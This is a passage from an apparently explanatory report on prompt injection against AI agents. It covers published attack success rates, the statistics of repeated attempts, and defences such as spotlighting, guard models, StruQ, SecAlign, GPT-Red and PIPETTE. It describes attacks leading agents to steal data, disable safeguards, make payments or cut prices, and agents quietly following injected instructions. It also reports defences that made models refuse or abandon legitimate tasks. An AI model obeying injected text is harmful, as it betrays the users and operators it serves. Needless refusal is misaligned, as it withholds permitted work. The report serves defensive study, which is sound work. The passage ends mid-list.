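The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 4.8 percent of the time against tool-using agents, 3.1 percent in computer use and 2.5 percent in coding. The coding scenarios used real transcripts from coding agents, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these may have resembled the models' safety training.

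The 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 is the share of attempts that succeeded. Participants found at least one attack that worked on it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 percent, and at least one that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The results for individual models leave out four scenarios from a trial round.) The share of scenarios matters more than the share of attempts to a company whose attackers can keep trying and need to succeed only once.

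The concealment rule also lowers the published rates. A payment to a thief is harmful even if the agent mentions it, although a hidden attack is worse because the user doesn't know to undo the damage. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and about 53 percent of those passed the check on the reply. For Opus 4.5, only 24 percent passed. Dividing its published rate of 0.5 percent by 0.24 suggests that it took the harmful action in about 2 percent of attempts.

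Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single-turn attack, because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. But a skilled attacker could exceed these rates, which average over people of very different ability, although a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The organisers also counted every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, even if the participant was only experimenting. Of the 67,634 attempts submitted for judging, 13 percent succeeded. The competition did not cover attacks that develop over several turns.

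Afterwards, the organisers tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded 0 percent of the time against Opus 4.5. Testers who develop their attacks on a weak model will therefore make a strong one look safer than it is. Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model, so one run of each attack is not enough.

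Newer models have replaced all 13, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. Of the collected attacks, 16 percent worked against Gemini 3 Pro, a next-generation model that the organisers added for the repeat tests, compared with 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### One company's models in different settings

Anthropic's reports show how much the attack success rate depends on what the agent is doing. In the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, as summarised by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

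The table shows the equivalent results for Opus 5 when it reasoned before answering. The safeguards in the first two rows were probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test used "auto mode", which combines these probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successes without safeguards | Successes with safeguards |
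|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | None |

The share of attempts that succeed is now nearly the same for coding and the graphical interface. But attackers succeeded in about a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 graphical ones, so a buyer could rank the two settings either way, depending on the measure.

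A good result in one setting does not guarantee a good result in another. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model than Opus 5, had an attack rate of 0.45 percent in coding and 29.7 percent in the browser test without safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser, at 0.93 percent, but worse with a graphical interface, at 2.25 percent.

The coding figure for Opus 5 may also be too favourable. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. In the competition, attacks developed on weaker models worked poorly against stronger ones. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might succeed more often.

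Anthropic also reported results on a wider benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent of the time with 15. The closest model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5 percent within 15 attempts. Anthropic excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because participants had developed some of the attacks against it, which put it at a disadvantage.

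Versions of a model with similar names can differ a great deal. On the same benchmark, attack rates within 15 attempts were 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. A product that sends simple requests to a cheaper model needs a separate test of that model, because an attacker may be able to make a request look simple. Cheaper models can improve too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported progress in October with Claude Haiku 5.5.

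### Repeated attempts

The earlier formula for an agent that reads many tool results also applies to repeated attempts. If k independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, p is 0.002 and k is 15, which gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0 percent, but Anthropic reported 2.0 percent. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because 0.15 percent, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2 percent, would still give 2.2 percent.

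Other results show the same pattern, including the figures for Opus 4.5 from an earlier Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes that test.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
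| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The attempts are not independent because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Let pᵢ be the success rate in scenario i. Averaged over m scenarios, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

(1/m) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

This equals the simple formula only if every scenario has the same rate. Otherwise it is lower, because further successes in an easy scenario add nothing after the first. If one of the 28 scenarios had a rate of 5.6 percent and the others had a rate of zero, the average would be 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.1 percent for 15, which is close to what Anthropic reported. The real rates probably varied less than this, but some variation of this kind would explain the gap.

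In the other Opus 5 results, the successes were concentrated in a small number of scenarios. In the graphical test, 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54 percent), all in the same scenario. In the browser test without safeguards, 3.7 percent of attempts succeeded. If that rate had applied to every scenario, attackers would have succeeded at least once within ten attempts in about 40 of the 129 scenarios. They did so in only 11, where more than four in ten attempts worked on average.

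The average attack success rate is too high for most scenarios and far too low for a few. In the one vulnerable graphical scenario, 7.5 percent of attempts succeeded, and an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly get through. System owners need to know which kind of scenario their system resembles, so test results should list the scenarios where attacks succeeded as well as the overall rate.

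Attempts can also be dependent in the opposite way. An attacker who learns from each response may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first, and the simple formula would then underestimate the risk. A success rate measured after 15 attempts is therefore better evidence than one calculated from the single-attempt rate, but neither supports a confident prediction for 1,000 attempts.

### What zero successes can prove

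In July 2026, a headline read The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, based on the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded. A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. The highest rate that is still compatible with it, at 95 percent confidence, is the p for which a run of n failures would have a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 129 independent trials, p is about 2.3 percent, or one scenario in 43. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation. By this rule, if all 50 of the clothes shop's test reviews failed, the shop still could not rule out a success rate of about 6 percent. It would need about 3,000 different reviews to show that the rate was below 0.1 percent.

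Anthropic's attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Using all 1,290 attempts as the sample size would reduce the limit to 0.23 percent, but attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of scenarios is the safer choice. Testing the same scenarios with and without reasoning does not double the sample either.

The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will meet, but Anthropic selected them, and attackers look for cases that the testers missed. Another test, commissioned by Anthropic, also found no successful attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode, in 72 scenarios with ten runs each. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), by the security researcher who writes as wunderwuzzi, then reported success rates of 60 to 80 percent, in a small sample, for a targeted attack on Anthropic's coding agent in that mode.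 The coding agent is a different product from the one in the browser test, and a small sample cannot establish a typical rate, but the result shows that a zero on a fixed set of scenarios gives little assurance against an attack designed for the particular system.

The headline also overstates the model's role in the result. The Decoder itself notes that the zero depends on auto mode. The safeguards also reduced Mythos 5's rate from 29.7 percent to zero, and with them only one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8. For a browser agent built on Opus 5 without comparable safeguards, the 3.7 percent figure is the better starting point. Anthropic's Claude Cowork uses the probes even when auto mode is off, so neither figure describes it exactly in that configuration.

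The model itself still improved a lot. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Opus 5. With auto mode, a browser agent is far harder to mislead than one from a year earlier. But Anthropic's browser results do not include success at ordinary work, the sixth item in the shop's plan, so they do not show how many legitimate actions auto mode blocked. A test of this size, run by the company that sells the product, does not justify calling the problem "solved". Anthropic itself called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5.

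### Newer models and a vendor's contrasting result

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. However, the card's summary also says the model is "more likely than previous models to follow malicious" instructions. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) omits this caveat and describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.

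Both statements can be true, because each test covers only certain entry points and kinds of instruction. The Opus 5 card, for example, defines prompt injection as an instruction hidden in tool results, which excludes text that users copy from a website and paste into the chat. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the topics where the new model needs different handling. This advice may be unrelated to the caveat, but an operator whose users paste in emails or web pages should test that entry point separately.

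The card for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, also has a section on prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But buyers can't directly compare different companies' cards, because the companies run different tests. VentureBeat compared their documents in June 2026 and found that Anthropic had used Gray Swan's tests and its own browser scenarios for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI had used an internal test of connectors, which link the model to other services, for GPT-5.5. Google split its safety information between a model card and a separate report.

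PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* puts models from many companies through the same test. PromptArmor took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attacker's goals included data theft and ransomware. The table shows some of the results, with ranges based on PromptArmor's 95 percent margin of error.

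| Model | Attack success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 0.2–4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8–11.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 5.8–14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 5.8–14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 26.6–40.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.4–95.4% |

The ranges for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap so much that the test does not show which is safer. Gemini 4 Carbon did better than Fable 5.2 by a clearer margin. The leaderboard does not include GPT-6.2.

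For Opus 5, PromptArmor's 10 percent is 50 times the Gray Swan rate for one attempt and five times the rate within 15 attempts. Some of the difference may come from the longer tasks, which give the model more to read and do. The choice of attacks probably matters too. PromptArmor advertises that its benchmark has the highest success rates against leading models from every provider, so the results are better evidence of what strong attacks can do than of how an ordinary attacker would fare. PromptArmor, as a security vendor, also has a reason to publish high rates, and Anthropic has a reason to publish low ones.

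The two tests agree more closely on which model is safer than on how often attacks succeed. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 a tenth as often as against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, and about a third as often on PromptArmor's. Published rates are therefore most useful for choosing between models that faced the same attacks under the same conditions. They are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against the shop's assistant, which has its own system prompt, tools and filters. The shop still needs to test the finished system.

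## Marking, filtering and training against injected instructions

If the clothes shop's test shows that too many attacks succeed, its developers can try to make the assistant harder to mislead. They can mark untrusted text so that the model recognises it, filter the text before the model reads it, or choose a model trained to ignore instructions from the wrong source. These defences lower the attack success rate, but they don't create the enforced boundary that language models lack, and any of them can make the assistant worse at its ordinary work.

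### Marking untrusted text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft described an approach they called "spotlighting" in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Developers mark untrusted text in one of three ways, and the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to obey anything that carries it.

- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text.
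- **Datamarking** replaces every space in it with an unusual character. A review that reads "The jacket runs small" becomes "The^jacket^runs^small", so the mark runs through the whole passage.
- **Encoding** rewrites the text in a code such as base64, which turns it into a string of seemingly random characters. The model has to decode the text as it works.

The researchers put simple injections into 1,000 documents and asked several models to summarise them. Without protection, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed more than half of the injections. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, while delimiters roughly halved the rate. Datamarking cut it to 3.1 percent, and encoding cut it to zero.

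Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding reduced them sharply because GPT-3.5 Turbo, unlike the stronger GPT-4, could not decode text reliably. Hines and colleagues advised against relying on delimiters because an attacker who learns the system prompt can imitate them.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's later adaptation of spotlighting, which inserts a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. Google's tests suggested that this method works mainly by breaking up the tokens in trigger phrases, and that it would probably be weaker in some languages. If so, spotlighting works more by disrupting familiar attacks than by teaching the model where text came from.

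### Filters and guard models

The simplest filter searches for known attack phrases. David C warns against this approach because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. A guard model is a separate model or classifier that judges whether a passage contains an attack. It usually sits between a tool and the agent, and if it flags a result, the software withholds the text or replaces it with a notice. Developers can add one to a commercial model they cannot retrain.

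*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for agents. The tests used Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and five kinds of attack. The table shows averages across the attacks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% |
| Delimiters | 29.1% | 43.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% |
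| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |

The averages combine very different results for different attacks. PromptGuard, a guard model from Meta, stopped almost every attempt with three of the five attacks, but the other two succeeded 20 and 31 percent of the time. The agent also finished fewer tasks with either guard model, probably because the software discarded the whole email or page along with the injection. The shop could lose a genuine review or a customer's delivery instructions this way.

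### Training models to rank instructions by source

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to give language models something like the separate inputs that protect databases from SQL injection. The application supplies the developer's instruction and the untrusted text separately. Software deletes any copies of its reserved separators from the untrusted text, then uses those separators to join the two parts. The researchers trained the model on examples, some of which had an instruction in the untrusted text that the correct answer did not follow.

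The model still processes both parts together, so this separation depends on what it has learned. StruQ reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack tested to less than 2 percent. But one automated attack still succeeded 58 percent of the time, down from 97 percent against an unprotected Llama model. The researchers described StruQ as "not yet fully secure".

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy has more levels. As proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), it ranks the system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above tool results. A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. If a customer asks, the shop's assistant should reply in Spanish, but it should not sell a jacket for a penny.

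The researchers made training examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request into parts, such as a poem's length and language, and placed the parts at different levels. They then trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For simplicity, they treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

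The method made GPT-3.5 Turbo more resistant to many attacks, including some types absent from the training data, but the model also began to refuse some harmless requests. OpenAI later used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels, with training that accounts for how serious each violation is.

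Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that a model also needs to see the answer it should avoid. Let x be a CV with a hidden instruction, y₁ an honest score and y₂ the approval that the instruction demands. StruQ's training minimises

−log p(y₁ | x)

which makes the honest score more likely. SecAlign trains the model to prefer one answer to the other, in effect widening the gap

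log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x)

In the researchers' tests, no hand-written attack succeeded against SecAlign, and automated attacks mostly succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) disputes the earlier impression that StruQ and SecAlign leave a model about as useful as before. A judge rated the trained models' answers about as good as an unprotected model's, but other tests showed some loss of usefulness. Attack scores against StruQ on two benchmarks also ranged from 0.07 to 1.00, where 1.00 is complete success for the attacker, so an average would be a poor guide to any particular attack.

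### INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that covers all these kinds of defence. It has 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug, organising files or setting up software. The agent works in an isolated environment and issues one command at a time. In the 56 attack scenarios, the attacker tries to steal data, change it without permission, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or introduce malicious software. The injections appear in material the agent encounters as it works, including files, settings and command output.

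In 26,220 runs of 19 models without any defence, attacks succeeded on average 19.6 percent of the time according to a model that judged each run, and 15.4 percent according to software that looked for concrete results, such as a stolen file. Both figures are approximate. In a sample that included many disputed cases, the judging model missed 40 percent of the successful attacks that people had identified.

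By the judge's count, attack success rates ranged from 3.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A spending limit cut Claude's runs short, so its figure is not evidence of safety. More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 had a rate of 26.3 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step in the user's task. It completed that task in 94.3 percent of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

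To compare defences, the researchers used five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable.

| Defence | What it does | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Added instructions | Tells the agent to follow only the user's original task, and repeats this after every tool result | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | Labels each tool result and tells the agent not to obey instructions in it | 25.7% |
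| Paraphrasing | Has a model rewrite each tool result as neutral information | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | Blocks results that this chat-safety classifier flags | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | Blocks results that this chat-safety classifier flags | 44.0% |

Added instructions did best in this experiment, even though a warning barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo in the spotlighting tests. Newer models may follow such warnings better, or the constant reminders may have helped. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

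The defences' effect on how often models completed the user's tasks varied by model. Added instructions raised the completion rate by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 for GPT-4o mini, but lowered it by 16.9 for Gemma-3-12B. Delimiters lowered it by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 for GPT-4o mini. Every defended run contained an attack, so these figures don't show how the defences affect task completion when there is no attack. A developer who adds such instructions would need to measure that separately.

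The chat-safety classifiers probably did badly because they were designed to catch harmful conversation, and an instruction to lower a software package's version number contains nothing offensive or obviously dangerous. The result is therefore little evidence about guard models trained to detect injections, but it is a good reason not to buy a general "AI safety filter" for that purpose.

In a separate test, training with Meta-SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, also reduced the attack success rate, from 25.8 to 11.5 percent on a small Llama model and from 29.6 to 7.8 percent on a larger one.

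The comparison of defences is rough because the researchers tested the first three on only seven of the ten tasks for most models. The attackers also did not adapt their attacks to each defence, so a determined attacker may succeed more than 14.3 percent of the time. However, when the researchers repeated successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22 percent still worked. Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, so the rates will probably differ, though the defences may still rank in the same order.

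### GPT-Red

Developers need many attacks to train a model against, and people write them slowly. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) introduced a much stronger automated attacker.

GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It writes an injection, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red was rewarded when an attack worked, and the defenders were rewarded when they resisted the attack and finished their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

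To measure GPT-Red's strength, OpenAI recreated scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of them, compared with 13 percent for human attackers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order another item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel a customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws and said in July that new safeguards were being tested.

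OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to train every main model since GPT-5.3. One type of direct injection that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time worked on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10 percent of the time. Overall, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

These results are good evidence that training against a strong attacker works, but the 0.05 percent figure covers only direct injections, whereas most of the serious attacks on agents are indirect. It also measures resistance to the attacker that helped train the model, although in scenarios held back from training. In Gray Swan's test, described in the previous section, attackers succeeded against the same model 20 percent of the time within 15 attempts.

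### A larger set of attacks and a weaker defence

An automated attacker can produce thousands of successful attacks that all rely on the same few tricks. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in an earlier post, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. The *PIPETTE* study, published in November 2026, tested how this lack of variety affects training.

The researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second training method. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three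 attacks compromised.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, learning from example answers | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, learning from example answers | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The larger set produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but only the first difference is large; the others amount to one or two tasks and could be chance. The test was also deliberately hard. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

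The researchers attribute this to the way both tools kept reusing techniques that had worked. Each tool has a mechanism to encourage variety, but it rewards new wording even when the technique stays the same. The researchers used a language model to grade the variety of techniques and did not check its grades against human judgement. They also do not claim that lack of variety was the only cause.

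PIPETTE, their remedy, changes what the attacking model earns. Let s be 1 if an attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let E be a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the techniques already found explain it. The attacker earns an extra reward of

s × (1 − E)

so a successful attack that repeats an old technique earns almost nothing extra. With this reward, the attacking model collected 8,299 attacks against Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other tools. Training on them nevertheless gave the strongest defence in all four set-ups. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself, and a buyer should ask a vendor how many different techniques its training covered as well as how many attacks.

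PIPETTE also changes how the defending agent learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a whole task as pass or fail, so an agent that ignores the injection but abandons the task gets the same score as one that obeys the injection. This can teach an agent to stop whenever a document looks suspicious. After this kind of training on PISmith's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 26 percent of attack-free tasks, down from 40 percent.

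PIPETTE instead trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It also marks each token the agent writes, using

log [p(token | told to ignore the injection) / p(token | told to obey it)]

A positive mark encourages the token and a negative one discourages it, which helps the agent learn where it went wrong.

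Defences whose developers reported nearly perfect results have failed against adaptive attackers. The next table, also from the *PIPETTE* study, therefore gives results for both fixed and adaptive attacks. The adaptive attackers had about 250 attempts at each of the 40 difficult tasks, so the two columns are not directly comparable. SecOPD is another recent training method.

| Model and defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tasks where the stronger adaptive attack succeeded | Attack-free tasks completed |
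|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 13.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 17.7% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, instruction hierarchy only | 47.3% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, PIPETTE added | 2.2% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

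The trained models perform similarly on fixed attacks but differ on adaptive ones, where PIPETTE does best on every model, with little or no loss of performance in ordinary work. But the attackers used a small model to write their injections, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might achieve more. They also trained each agent only once, rather than searching the trained agent for new weaknesses and training it again. OpenAI's much larger programme comes closer to that repeated process.

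### Can training end the problem?

The NCSC argues that none of these defences gives the model the boundary it lacks between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed. David C therefore advises security teams to manage it as a lasting risk and to distrust any product that claims to "stop" it.

David C also cites the history of SQL injection as a reason for caution. Many companies built SQL databases into their websites before they had dealt with SQL injection, and about a decade of break-ins followed before safer defaults became common. The same could happen with AI if companies rely on a fix for prompt injection that never arrives.

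The AI laboratories' case for training rests on falling attack success rates. GPT-Red's attacks have succeeded less often against each new OpenAI model, and Anthropic's recent models also resist attacks much better in the company's own tests. OpenAI expects to continue this progress by devoting more computing power to stronger attackers, so that each generation of models helps to protect the next. It does not claim that training is enough by itself, and still uses human testers, other safeguards and monitoring.

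The two cases are compatible, because a rate can keep falling without ever reaching zero. An operator needs to know whether it will fall far enough. Suppose attackers make 10,000 independent attempts a month on a company's agents. At OpenAI's figure of 0.05 percent, about five succeed each month. At one in a million, one succeeds about every eight years. Many companies would accept that rate for an agent that issues refunds, but perhaps not for one that controls a power station.

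The best evidence would come from outside attackers who had no part in the training, could adapt to each model and had more time and money with each generation. The laboratories' case would be much stronger if the effort needed for a first success kept multiplying, even in the most vulnerable scenarios, while the NCSC's case would be much stronger if new techniques kept restoring high success rates until developers trained against them. OpenAI's account supports both sides so far, because larger-scale training greatly reduced the success of known attacks but also uncovered new ones that broke existing models.

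Such tests would also have to show that the models remained useful, and would need to be very large. By the rule of three from the previous section, showing that the attack success rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent attempts without a success, roughly 11 times as many as the public competition received.

Even that result would not be a guarantee. To refute the claim that prompt injection can never be fully remedied, someone would have to build a language model that cannot treat data as instructions, however an attacker words the data. PIPETTE and GPT-Red only change what a model tends to do, so neither attempts this.

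## Limiting what a misled model can do

Marking, filtering and training reduce the number of successful injections, but some will still get through. A designer can prepare for these by assuming that an attacker controls the model's output and using ordinary software to restrict what that output can cause.

### Permissions, links, caps and isolation

An attacker cannot misuse access the model doesn't have. If a support assistant reaches the order database through an account that can read only the signed-in customer's records, it cannot fetch anyone else's, whatever instructions it receives. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a booking assistant by giving it exactly the access its user has. A dishonest user then cannot use it to learn about other people's calendars, but an injection in a hotel's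 description can still make the assistant misuse the user's own access.

Software can also strip links and images from the model's output, which closes the route that the EchoLeak and Agentforce attacks used to send data out. A list of approved addresses is weaker, because a domain on it may expire and because approved requests can themselves leak information. In an example from Dongol (2026), *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, an injection makes the agent request either an approved page or a forbidden one, depending on a secret. The software blocks the forbidden request, but an attacker who can see whether the approved one went out still learns something about the secret.

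Spending caps limit the total loss. If the payment software allows refunds of up to £20 each and £200 a day, an attacker can take at most £200 a day, however many injections succeed. The attacker can also block genuine refunds until the next day by using up the cap. Dongol found this problem in a model of an agent that could send only one message per task. The injected message went out first, and the software then blocked the one the user wanted.

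The usual precaution for agents that run code is to isolate them on a separate or simulated computer without the user's passwords and files. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to delay decisions. The agent's file changes go into a copy, and a proxy outside the simulated computer can hold its network requests. Written rules settle the clear cases, and the agent keeps working while the unclear ones wait. If a web page has led the agent to add a script to a project, the script stays in the copy until it runs and its behaviour shows its purpose.

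On AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks used in the *PIPETTE* study, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. With no attack present, the agent completed 85.1 percent of tasks, about the same as without protection (82.7 percent). A strict setting that refused every unclear case completed only 42.7 percent and was not measurably safer. By default, a language model decides the unclear cases, and an injection can mislead that model too, so the software guarantees only that nothing leaves until someone or something releases it.

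### Lowering privileges to match the text

David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a stranger who emails a company cannot use its payment system, so a model reading that email should not be able to use it either.

Most contexts contain text by several people. Let A(t) be the set of actions that the author of text t may take. The rule then allows the model only

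P = A(t₁) ∩ A(t₂) ∩ … ∩ A(tₙ)

which are the actions that every author may take. *SPA* (2026) describes a way to enforce a rule of this kind. Software combines the trust labels of everything the planning model has read, then checks each later tool call against the combined label and the labels of the call's own arguments.

The software has to withdraw the tools before the model receives the untrusted text, or an injection could trigger them before they are removed. It must restore them only in a new session without that text. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent got its sending tool back when the user made the next request, but the previous email was still in the context, so instructions in it could make the agent use the tool.

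Dongol proved, using the proof checker Isabelle, that this approach can prevent leaks. If the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted text, an injection cannot reveal any secret that the agent's planned work would not have revealed anyway. The proof applies to agents whose plan is fixed in advance and to injections that each make a single tool call. It covers attackers who see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not those who also see their exact timing. It does not cover harms other than leaks, such as an unwanted refund.

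The rule makes an assistant much less useful if its job is to read strangers' messages and act on them. For example, an email assistant that cannot send mail after reading outside messages cannot reply to a customer.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, keeps a stranger's message away from the model that chooses an agent's actions, so the agent can still act after opening the message. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explain how it works. Suppose an employee of the clothes shop asks an office assistant to find the delivery date in the supplier's latest email and send it to the warehouse.

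1. **Plan.** A "privileged" model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the date and send the date to the warehouse.
2. **Run.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program line by line. Nothing in the email can add a line.
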